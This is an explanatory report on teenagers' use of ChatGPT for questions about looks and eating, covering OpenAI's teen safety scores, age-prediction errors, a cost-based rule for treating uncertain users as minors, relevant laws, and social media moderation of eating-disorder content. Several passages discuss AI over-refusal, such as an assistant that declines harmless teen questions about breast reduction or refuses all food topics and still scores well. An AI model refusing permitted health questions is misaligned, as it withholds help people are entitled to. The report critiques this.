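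Comparing the same prompts before and after a launch is sensible, but it can't show what caused the differences. OpenAI changed the models in ChatGPT on 6 August, during the first round of testing, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second. The Institute acknowledges that a change of model could explain some of its findings. The questions may have disappeared because of the teenage settings, the new models or both. A teenager gets the same replies either way, but OpenAI would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

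The assessment also took place only in the United States, on accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed, which matters for judgements such as whether a reply is clinically sound. It also did not test voice conversations or image generation. Image generation is especially relevant here because a teenager could ask ChatGPT to show them with a smaller nose and then compare the picture with their reflection.

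The Institute is not neutral, since Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger protection of children online. But it does not simply oppose OpenAI. Common Sense Media advised OpenAI on the safety policies for developers that came out in March, OpenAI fact-checked the assessment before publication, and the Institute credited ChatGPT with many good answers.

### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI began publishing separate test results for under-18s in August 2026. It tested its new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, on difficult examples derived from real use of its products. The scores measure how well the models followed OpenAI's standards for teenagers. The table compares their scores in four of the six categories with those of the June version of the previous ChatGPT model.

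| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Age-restricted goods and services, dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

Every model OpenAI listed scored lowest on eating disorders out of the six categories. One likely reason is that dangerous requests about food often resemble ordinary ones. A request for a way to self-harm is usually recognisable, but a question about low-calorie lunches could come from almost anyone.

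The score on eating disorders improved by about 17 percentage points, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the new models and the older ones. If each example counted once, a gap that large would be insignificant only with fewer than about 50 examples. Either the test was very small or OpenAI's statement about significance is wrong, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

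OpenAI reported further progress in September, with GPT-6 Astra doing better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. The two that improved most were the eating disorders category and the one covering age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran this test with its under-18 protections in place, so the result is more relevant to what a teenager would see, provided that ChatGPT knows the user is a teenager.

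### Why the scores are not everyday error rates

OpenAI chose some of the hardest cases it could find, and most conversations are much easier, so a score of 81% does not mean that ChatGPT gives teenagers a bad answer to one in five questions about food.

For example, suppose teenagers send 10,000 messages about food, and 100 of them are as hard as the ones in the test. A model with a score of 81% would fail on about 19 of those 100. If it also failed on one in a thousand of the easier messages, that would add about ten more, for a total of about 29 failures, or 0.3% of all the messages. The share of hard messages and the failure rate on easier ones are invented. OpenAI has not published the real figures, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation properly.

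An average over all teenagers can also hide what happens to the few who are ill. A girl with an eating disorder is much more likely to send the hard messages, and she may send several in an evening. If each message had a 19% chance of a bad answer, independently of the others, she would have about a 65% chance of at least one bad answer in five messages. The everyday error rate therefore understates her risk, while the score on the hard test overstates the risk for most of her classmates.

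Hard test sets can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its main safety tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Those models are bound to find the tests difficult, and a new model may do better partly because it makes different mistakes. Checking whether it makes fewer would require a fresh set of examples. The under-18 tests may have the same problem, since they also draw on challenging examples from real use.

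OpenAI's measure is also limited because it checks whether a reply breaks the company's rules, not whether it helps. An assistant that refused to discuss food with anyone under 18 could score almost perfectly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings. But that result covers legitimate requests in general, and doesn't show how often the model refuses to answer a teenager's reasonable question about breast reduction.

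### Academic benchmarks

Researchers outside the companies have also begun to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) introduces QH-BENCH, which tests 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on invented scenarios involving Chinese adolescents. It scores single replies in one part and whole conversations in the other. Even the leading models in each part scored below zero on some cases.

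QH-BENCH uses a language model as the judge and warns that a good score doesn't show that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised. It tests whole conversations, which is especially relevant to questions about looks. "Noses vary a lot, and yours sounds normal" may be a reasonable reply to a teenager who asks once. By the tenth time, the same reply has become part of the reassurance seeking, which a test that scores single replies would not detect.

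Other researchers have focused on eating disorders. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of AI safety in conversations about them, cites mPACT-ED, a benchmark led by psychologists, and KORA, a broader child safety benchmark. Pucci and colleagues' work with eating disorder clinicians is closer to clinical practice than OpenAI's tests, because clinicians can object to an answer that breaks no rule but would still worry them if a patient read it.

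### No direct test of ratings or surgery

None of these tests reports how an assistant responds when a teenager asks for an appearance rating or advice about cosmetic surgery. Pucci and colleagues cite a study that may come closest. It examines chatbots' answers to simulated adolescents who ask about food, weight or looks, but its title doesn't mention ratings or procedures. CCDH's Sophie disliked her looks, but her 20 prompts were about eating disorders. OpenAI's category for age-restricted goods and services could include Botox for a 15-year-old in England, where it is illegal at that age, but the company doesn't say that it does.

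OpenAI opposes appearance ratings for teenagers and advertises extra care with content that promotes extreme beauty standards. These are two of its clearest commitments on looks, but no one has published a test of either, though both could be tested in an afternoon with a few photographs. The most direct evidence comes from journalists, who described a custom chatbot that rated men's faces and an adult account that received measured advice about Botox.

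The results on eating disorders give some reason for optimism. It is harder to get a dangerous diet from ChatGPT than it was in 2025. OpenAI trains its models on body-image risks alongside eating disorders, and a model that refuses to help a girl hide her body checking may also decline to score her face.

But an assistant that handles eating disorders well may not handle cosmetic questions well. Most adults would recognise the warning sign in a request to lose weight before a weigh-in, while a question about the cost of nose surgery has no obvious one. The danger depends on things the assistant may not know, such as how the nose looks to other people and how many times the teenager has asked before. A model can learn to refuse particular requests about food without learning to notice when an ordinary request has become a compulsion.

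A useful test would therefore need to include more than forbidden requests. Researchers could send identical questions from accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds, using computer-generated faces to avoid using real children's photographs. They could include harmless questions about haircuts and a medical one about back pain from heavy breasts, and count any refusal to help as a failure. They could also ask about the same nose ten times in one conversation, then ask again in a new one. Clinicians who treat BDD could judge whether the assistant detected the repetition and what it did next.

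## What should an assistant do when it does not know the user's age?

OpenAI's rules for teenagers apply only when ChatGPT treats the user as a teenager, and a 14-year-old can avoid them by entering a false date of birth. An assistant unsure of the user's age should consider both how likely the user is to be a minor and how much harm a wrong guess either way would do. That harm depends on the request, so the same doubt about age can justify caution about rating a face but not about explaining breast reduction.

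### How services estimate age

Age assurance means any way of establishing a user's age. The simplest is self-declaration, in which a service asks for a date of birth and accepts the answer. This collects little data, but a child with a reason to lie can get past it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an adult age on it.

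A document check is the most precise way to tell whether someone close to 18 is an adult, because a passport or driving licence gives an exact date of birth. But some adults have no accepted document, and a teenager can borrow an older sister's. Comparing the photo on the document with a live selfie makes a borrowed document harder to use.

Phones and app stores can also pass an age range to an app. A parent may have entered the child's age when setting up the phone, so the child doesn't have to prove it to every service. The age range will be wrong if the parent entered the wrong age, and a child using a parent's tablet will look like an adult. There seem to be no published error rates for this method.

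Face estimation is the best-measured method. Software estimates a person's age from a selfie without identifying them. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested six algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They modelled "Challenge 25", a policy that requires anyone who looks younger than 25 to prove by other means that they are at least 18. The table shows the range of results across the six algorithms on photos taken in immigration offices.

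| Cut-off | 17-year-olds who pass as old enough | Adults aged 18 to 71 who need another check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated age 25 | 4.7% to 35.3% | 8.2% to 12.2% |
| Estimated age 28 | 1.5% to 12.3% | 13.7% to 20.9% |

A higher cut-off stops more minors but inconveniences more adults. The adult figures give equal weight to every age up to 71, so they understate the inconvenience to young adults. With a cut-off of 25, between 62% and 94% of 18-year-olds would need another check, depending on the algorithm.

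The errors also vary by sex and region of birth. Four of the six algorithms were clearly more likely to pass underage girls than underage boys. The one from Yoti, a British company, classified 9.0% of girls aged 14 to 17 as at least 25, but only 1.2% of boys. This is a particular problem here because body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) was much more common in girls in the English survey. Make-up could widen the gap, but the study didn't measure its effect. Another algorithm passed 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and 6% of those born in Eastern Europe.

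Newer age-estimation algorithms are probably better. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate of minors wrongly passed in a later round of NIST's Challenge 25 test was 1.7%, although that figure may cover a different mix of ages.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), a study funded by the Australian government, tested facial age estimation on large numbers of schoolchildren. Estimates for 17-year-olds were off by an average of about 2.4 years. With a minimum age of 16, the systems passed 73% of 15-year-olds and 59% of 14-year-olds. According to the study's table, they also rejected 14% of 16-year-olds and 9% of 17-year-olds, although the text gives lower figures. With an age limit of 18, the share of minors who got through approached zero only when the systems required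 an estimated age of 21 or 22.

The trial therefore recommends a buffer. A service for adults might accept people who look 21 or older, reject those who look under 15, and ask everyone in between for other evidence of their age. This works for a website that must either admit or refuse each user, but an assistant has more options because it can change what it says.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a machine-learning model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active and how its use changes over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user discusses as a signal. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer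 experience when it is not confident about someone's age.

Each of these signals is weak on its own. A mother asking on her daughter's behalf may bring up braces and school photographs, just as the daughter might. An adult student may use the assistant at the same times of day as a teenager.

When the model flags an adult as possibly under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to the teenage version, which has tighter limits on sensitive content. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, does the verification using a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

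In January, OpenAI promised that adults wrongly treated as minors would always have a fast, simple way to correct the error. According to its help page, users whose experience changed because of an updated age prediction can still verify their age, but for others the option depends on the account. Some phones also show the option to people who can't use it.

Adults with BDD who avoid cameras may find it unpleasant to have to take a selfie to prove their age. OpenAI says people who cannot take one can use a government ID instead, but the ID also has a photo.

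TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult subscribers who were wrongly given the teenage version. Several objected less to the restrictions than to having to submit a selfie or ID to remove them. The article relies on complaints, so it can't show how many adults the system misclassifies, and OpenAI has not published a rate.

OpenAI's age-prediction system classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. The model may have improved since then. The same summary reports about 100 million underage weekly users. If all of them depended on age prediction, about 12 million teenagers a week would get the adult version. The real number should be lower, because teenagers who give their true age go straight into the teenage version.

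It is hard to say whether 12% is good for this kind of system. The Australian trial, which calls the method age inference, did not measure providers' error rates. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) assessed providers by reading their documents and interviewing them, so its finding that age inference is effective rests largely on what those providers said. One of its examples is a language model that recognises preteen slang, which it rates as low-confidence evidence.

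### The accounts that stayed adult

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested whether ChatGPT would notice a child using an adult account. Its testers registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission. Some said outright that they were 13.

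ChatGPT never moved any of these accounts to the teenage version or asked for proof of age. Its replies acknowledged that the user was a minor and sometimes correctly gave the age as 13, but the testers saw no additional safeguards. The Institute worries that a parent who reads such a reply will assume the teenage protections are on.

This conflicts with the launch coverage in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), which reported that ChatGPT automatically places users who identify themselves as minors in the teenage version.

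The test used accounts that were only a week old. OpenAI uses account age as a signal and says that predictions change over time, so a real teenager with months of history might be easier to detect. Several accounts are also too few to estimate how often the system fails. But a user who says she is 13 has given better evidence than any activity pattern could, and a system that defaults to caution when unsure should have reacted to it.

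The failure seems to lie between the language model, which read the user's age, and the separate system that controls the account's settings, which did not act on it. OpenAI could fix this by switching on the teenage rules when a user clearly says in a conversation that they are a teenager, at least until they verify that they are an adult. Some adults would trigger the rules with a joke or a piece of fiction, but restricting them slightly for a while is a much smaller problem than giving a 13-year-old an adult's answers about dieting.

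### When to treat the user as a minor

An assistant that does not know a user's age can make the mistake of restricting an adult needlessly or of answering a minor as if they were an adult. Let *A* be the harm from the first mistake, *M* the harm from the second, and *p* the probability that the user is a minor.

If the assistant treats the user as a minor, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. If it treats the user as an adult, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Treating the user as a minor is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which rearranges to:

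*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*)

If treating a minor as an adult is nine times worse than restricting an adult, the assistant should use the teenage rules whenever the chance that the user is a minor is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. It should do so even when the user is probably an adult.

ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If about 100 million of them are underage, the chance that a given user is a minor is roughly 10 per cent. With no other information about the user, the two options are then almost equally good under the rule at this ratio of harms.

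Age prediction changes the probability that a user is a minor. Suppose a system labels 12% of minors as adults and 5% of adults as minors (the second figure is invented). Among 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, it would label 12 minors and 855 adults as adults, so someone with that label would have about a 1.4% chance of being a minor. It would label 88 minors and 45 adults as minors, so about a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults.

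The assistant should then update the probability again using what the user says. If a minor is 100 times as likely as an adult to write "I'm 13", that sentence would raise the chance that a user the system has labelled an adult is actually a minor from 1.4% to about 58%. A clue only eight times as common among minors would raise it to roughly 10%. "My mum says I have to wait until I'm 18" is probably at least that strong a clue, but a mention of homework probably isn't, since parents, teachers and university students mention it too.

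### The threshold depends on the request

A single threshold for every question would be a poor rule, because the costs vary so much. The ratios below are illustrative, not measured.

| Request | How many times worse it is to answer a minor as an adult | Treat the user as a minor above |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how breast reduction relieves back pain | 1 | 50% |
| Help choose a first Botox treatment | 4 | 20% |
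| Score a face from a photo | 19 | 5% |
| Plan rapid weight loss | 99 | 1% |

A factual account of breast reduction does little harm to a 16-year-old, but withholding it does some harm to a woman in pain. Scoring a teenager's face does more harm than refusing to score an adult's, because the adult loses very little. Given these ratios, an assistant that knows nothing about a user should give the adult answer to the first two requests and the teenage answer to the other two. Even when a user has been labelled an adult, the remaining 1.4% chance that they are a teenager is high enough to justify caution about rapid weight loss.

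Treating a minor as an adult is also a worse mistake the younger they are. Every method of judging age makes most of its mistakes near 18, where they matter least. A girl three weeks short of her 18th birthday can understand nearly everything an adult can, even if a clinic in England still can't give her cosmetic injections. Giving a 13-year-old the adult version is much worse, and the Institute's testers could not get ChatGPT to correct that mistake.

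Every workable policy accepts some risk to children, though some people object to trading a child's safety against an adult's convenience at all. Refusing any trade would set the threshold at zero, so the assistant would have to treat everyone as a child, even people who had shown a passport, because the passport might be borrowed. If developers publish how they weigh safety against convenience, other people can at least dispute it, but OpenAI has not published the weighting it uses.

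### Answers that suit either age

The assistant often doesn't need to decide whether the user is an adolescent, because a well-written cautious answer may serve an adult almost as well as an unrestricted one. If the cautious answer only adds a question about what prompted the request, an adult loses a few seconds. Even a small chance that the user is an adolescent then justifies the cautious answer, so the assistant can give it to everyone.

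Some caution helps adults too. Body dysmorphic disorder often lasts into adulthood, and a harsh rating of someone's looks can worsen it in adults as well as teenagers. Anthropic's usage policy already forbids critiques of someone's body shape or size, whatever the user's age. For appearance ratings, applying one rule to everyone is simpler than estimating each user's age, and it protects the teenagers whom age prediction misses.

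An assistant can also state how the answer depends on age. If a user in England asks about Botox, the assistant can explain what it does and add that clinics there cannot give it to under-18s for cosmetic reasons. That reply is useful to both a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old, and neither has to prove their age. The same approach works for questions about consent to surgery. It fails when the details themselves are dangerous, as with a crash diet, because saying the plan is only for adults won't stop a child from following it.

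The assistant can also ask the user's age, which takes little effort. If one user in ten is a minor, every adult answers honestly and half of the minors lie, then about 5% of those who say they are adults will be minors, compared with 10% of all users. As with screening questions, asking helps less if an honest answer ends the conversation, because minors then have more reason to lie.

### Privacy, exclusion and protection

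People who want stricter checks argue that the present system leaves too many children unprotected. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teenage version. Fowler works with the Youth AI Safety Institute, which recommends treating all users as underage unless they have been verified as adults. The Australian Government concluded from its trial of more than 60 technologies that age assurance is practical and achievable.

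Privacy advocates dispute that conclusion. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, said the trial's early claims were too favourable to the technology and that the evidence contradicted some of them. Its chair, John Pane, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025.

Age prediction raises its own privacy problem because, to find the minors, it has to analyse how everyone uses the service. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which is broadly favourable to age inference, warns that continuous monitoring of accounts can turn into profiling. People would especially not want such a profile to include their questions about their nose or weight. An adult can stop the predictions by verifying their age, but this requires giving Persona a selfie or an ID.

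The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that mandatory age checks shut out adults who have no ID and make it harder to read and speak anonymously. Estimating age from faces doesn't fully solve this. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that some systems were less accurate for people who are not white, and that Indigenous Australians were underrepresented in the training data. OpenAI also defends adults' freedom and presents age prediction as a way to "treat adults like adults" while protecting teenagers.

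The case for strict age checks is strongest for features that are dangerous to minors and of little value to adults, and weak for ordinary health information. Requiring ID before an assistant explains how breast reduction surgery works would keep the explanation from some adults who need it, while a determined teenager could find it on a hospital's website. Fowler's proposal also has a drawback for teenagers, because ChatGPT refuses most dangerous diet requests and the chatbot they use instead may not.

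### What the law requires

The laws that apply to chatbots in late 2026 mostly concern sexual content, self-harm and personal data. None of the main ones covers how an assistant should answer questions about changing one's looks or having cosmetic surgery.

**California** has regulated "companion chatbots" since January 2026. The definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so it may include general assistants. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take breaks and guard against sexually explicit material. The law doesn't require operators to find out which users are minors. A second law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operating systems to collect a user's age at set-up and pass an age range to apps, and it treats the developer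 of an app that receives this range as knowing the user's age. The ranges separate 13- to 15-year-olds from 16- and 17-year-olds, unlike ChatGPT's single teenage version. The Youth AI Safety Institute says a new California law will also require companies to turn off personalised advertising settings for teenagers.

In the **United Kingdom**, the Online Safety Act requires highly effective age checks on services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and services where users see one another's posts, so a private conversation with a chatbot that doesn't search the web can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but those duties would not cover a cruel but legal rating of a user's face. The data protection regulator's Children's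 Code is closer to the decision rule above. Under the code, online services that children are likely to use should either establish users' ages with as much certainty as the risk requires or give every user the protections meant for children.

The **European Union** does not generally require chatbots to check age. Its AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that pressed insecure teenagers to buy surgery, but probably not one that answered a question badly. Member states can set stricter rules. Italy requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, and OpenAI says Persona may ask users there for both a selfie and an ID.

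**Australia** goes furthest in regulating content. Industry codes that took effect for AI services in March 2026 require some chatbots to check users' ages before allowing sexual material or content that promotes self-harm or disordered eating. A chatbot could therefore have a legal duty to check age when a user asks for a crash diet, but probably not when a user asks it to rate their jawline. A separate minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, in force since December 2025, does not cover stand-alone chatbots, but it has been enforced on a large scale. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 under-16 accounts in Australia.

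## What has moderating eating-disorder content on social media shown?

Social media companies have tried since 2012 to keep eating-disorder content away from vulnerable users. When they banned particular words, many users switched to others. Warnings and labels have mostly failed to protect people who view the content anyway. Recommendation systems show the most body-focused content to the teenagers who feel worst about their bodies. AI assistants face some of the same problems, but unlike a feed, they can ask a user what is going on.

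### Banned tags and new spellings

Pro-eating-disorder content presents anorexia or bulimia as a lifestyle choice instead of an illness. After bad press in early 2012, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr promised to limit it. They concentrated on hashtags, the labels users add to posts so that strangers can find them. All three began showing help messages when people searched for certain tags, and Instagram also blocked the results for some of those tags.

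In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied about 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users got around restrictions on eating-disorder tags by misspelling them, as in the paper's title. The misspellings became more elaborate over time, and posts that used them attracted 15% to 30% more participation and support. Self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide also came up more often in these posts than in those of the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

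The study can't establish the claim in the university's headline that banning words makes the problem worse. The people who invented new spellings were probably the most committed, so their posts might have been more extreme even without the ban. The study also couldn't count people who searched for a blocked tag, found nothing and gave up.

Moderation clearly did not keep all newcomers out. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, analysed more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings of eating-disorder hashtags became more frequent and moved further from the original words. New members drove much of this change by adopting the most extreme spellings as they joined.

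The same thing has happened on TikTok. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) lists ten tags that its researchers classed as ways of evading moderation, though one is just the Polish word for anorexia. The tags were used 636 times in total, at least 337 of them alongside the ordinary tag #recovery. The researchers conclude that vulnerable users could come across harmful posts while searching for mainstream terms. But people who are recovering may also use altered spellings because they expect TikTok to suppress the normal ones.

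### Posts that a tag filter never sees

Tag bans also miss everything that has no tag. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, used Instagram's search for people, which still returned accounts with pro-eating-disorder words in their names or profiles when the matching tags were blocked. Gerrard found 96 such accounts, 74 of them public, and another 50 on Tumblr. Of the 2,612 posts examined, 779 (30%) had any hashtags.

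These users recognised one another by other signs, such as the goal weights in their profiles or a particular style of photograph. Many also wrote that they were not promoting anything, apparently to reassure moderators. Ordinary fitness accounts list goal weights too, and a moderator with a few seconds for each post is unlikely to work out whether a given weight is dangerous.

The 30% figure means that a filter that checked only hashtags would have missed most of what these accounts posted. It doesn't prove that the bans drove people away from hashtags, because Gerrard had no comparable sample from before 2012.

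The platforms also recommended the content they were trying to hide. When Gerrard browsed eating-disorder boards on Pinterest, Pinterest suggested related searches about wanting to die and sent emails with similar recommendations almost daily. Tumblr showed a help message to anyone who searched for certain terms, but users could scroll past it. When Gerrard chose to follow the word "bulimia", Tumblr promised on the same screen as the help message to deliver "all the best things about bulimia".

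### Recovery posts that Meta removed

Moderators can also remove posts that help people. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes two examples from Instagram in *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025).

One user had written about their eating disorder during an awareness week in 2023. Meta's automated system flagged the post more than two years later, and a human reviewer took it down. The other user, who identified as a mental health professional, had posted a series of images about how to talk to people who look thin. The third image advised against guessing someone's clothing size or saying they are wasting away. A reviewer saw only that image and decided it encouraged eating disorders. Meta removed it and barred the user from some features for 30 days.

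Both users appealed. In each case the next reviewer found nothing wrong with the post, but Meta required a second opinion, and the images failed to load for the second reviewer. Both posts stayed down until the Board took up the cases and Meta restored them.

The problem was that Meta's reviewers applied its written rules badly, in one case because they lacked the context. The rules themselves allow people to share their experiences and raise awareness, and the Board found them clear enough for these cases. Two cases can't show how often reviewers make such mistakes, and Meta answered none of the Board's 14 questions.

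### What Instagram showed to unhappy teenagers

The first widely read evidence from inside Meta was research leaked to The Wall Street Journal in 2021. In it, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that most girls with body-image problems said Instagram made no difference or helped. But it acknowledged that body image was the only one of 12 issues where girls who were struggling more often said Instagram made things worse than better.

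A later study looked at what teenagers saw. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed an internal document about posts that focus on body parts, judge body types or relate to disordered eating. These posts did not break Instagram's rules. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* carries the full Reuters story.

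Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies. Researchers then sampled by hand what those teenagers had seen over three months. Content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's broader categories of mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering made up 27% of what the 223 saw, compared with 13.6% for the others.

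Meta's existing screening tools, which were designed to catch posts that broke its rules, failed to detect 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers were not very surprised, because Meta had only recently begun building an algorithm to detect this other content. An unhappy teenager who scrolled through 1,000 posts would see about 105 of the body-focused ones, and if the same rate held for those, the tools would catch one or two.

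The researchers warned that they could not tell whether Instagram was making teenagers unhappy by showing them these posts, or whether unhappy teenagers were looking for the posts and causing the system to show them more. Both could be true. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust and thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and shows them more harmful content.

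*Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress* (Thai, Davis and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence that social media contributes to poor body image. The experiment randomly assigned 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25 to limit their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks or to carry on as normal. Those who cut down felt better about their looks and weight. But they cut down on all social media, so the experiment can't show that body-focused posts were responsible.

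The 2023–24 figures do not describe Instagram as it is now. Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024) announced tighter limits on sensitive content halfway through that school year. The company also told Reuters that it had halved the age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025, though nobody outside Meta appears to have checked that claim.

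Outsiders also see only the part of this research that leaks or comes out in court. Loupia's (2026) *Instagram aurait caché à son patron des données sur la sécurité* reports from a trial in California that a Meta lawyer had ordered staff in 2023 to delete some teen-safety figures from an internal presentation. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, denied asking anyone to keep such figures from him. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes court documents in which Meta rebuffed employees' attempts to study its effects on teenagers' health. But the documents that reach the public were often chosen by people suing or criticising Meta.

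### Audits from outside

Researchers without access to a company's data can open accounts as invented teenagers and record what appears. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), CCDH, the campaign group that also tested ChatGPT with invented 13-year-olds, opened TikTok accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Its researchers paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them. TikTok recommended eating-disorder content within eight minutes. Accounts whose usernames mentioned losing weight received about three times as many harmful videos as the others.

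Fake accounts that like every video about bodies only crudely imitate real teenagers. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) instead examined more than a million videos that TikTok delivered in a single month to 42 people with an eating disorder and 49 people without one. The group with eating disorders received more than four times as many dieting videos and about 44 times as many videos that the researchers classed as toxic eating-disorder content. The second ratio is so large partly because the healthy group saw hardly any toxic videos. This study also can't settle whether the eating disorders or the videos came first.

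Other audits have tested the safety features themselves. AP News' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025) covers a report by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, and four nonprofit groups. They called Instagram's protections for teenagers "woefully ineffective". They tested 47 features and judged that only eight worked as advertised. For example, they could easily get around the blocks on searches for self-harm content. The groups campaign against Meta, which disputed their findings.

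In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle a case brought by a coalition of US states. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists terms that include a ban for under-18s on filters that make people look as if they have had cosmetic procedures. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed without personalised recommendations. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram will introduce this option in December, and that the feed will show only posts from accounts the user follows, in the order they were posted. This removes the mechanism that Gerrard and the audits describe, but only for teenagers who turn the option on or whose parents do, and those who already follow dieting accounts will still see their posts.

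### Warning screens, labels and help messages

Platforms can also leave a post up and try to soften its effect. The evidence on these milder measures comes mostly from adults, often university students.

Warnings before distressing material don't seem to make it less distressing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the available experiments and found that people who got a warning felt more anxious before seeing the material and no better afterwards. In most studies, warnings did not lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances they made people more likely to look at it.

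Instagram's warning screen blurs an image and shows a notice that the user can tap to remove. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2023), most participants said they would uncover such an image, and people with more symptoms of mental illness were no more likely to leave it covered. A vague warning mainly makes people curious, but more specific wording can help a little. *Mind the information-gap* (Simister, Bridgland and colleagues, 2023) found that the screens put more people off when they described what was underneath.

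**Labels on edited images** have worked less well. *Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements* (Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with 120 and 114 female students. Some saw fashion advertisements without a label, some with a general notice that the image had been altered, and the rest with a notice that named the altered body parts. Overall, the labels did not change how the women felt about their bodies. But the detailed labels increased body dissatisfaction among women who habitually compared their looks with other people's, perhaps by drawing attention to the parts named.

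*Social media is not real life* (Fardouly and Holland, 2018) found that disclaimers on idealised social media pictures did not help young women either. *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers, 2020) reviewed the research as a whole and reached the same conclusion. Knowing that a picture is fake does not necessarily stop a viewer from wanting to look like it.

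**Help messages on searches** have the most promising evidence, although there is little of it. Chancellor suggested in 2016 that Instagram let people search for the banned tags, but link to organisations that offer help on the results page and suggest recovery-related searches. Her team did not test this.

*Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements* (Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest test, a trial on Microsoft's search engine. People who searched for pro-anorexia content saw advertisements. Some led to the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, and others to a large forum used by people with eating disorders and considered pro-anorexia by many outsiders.

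| What searchers saw | People | Change in pro-anorexia searches | Change in self-harm searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for the forum | 215 | −34% | −37% |
| Advertisement for another site | 2,650 | −15% | −3% |
| No advertisement | 11,314 | +57% | +4% |

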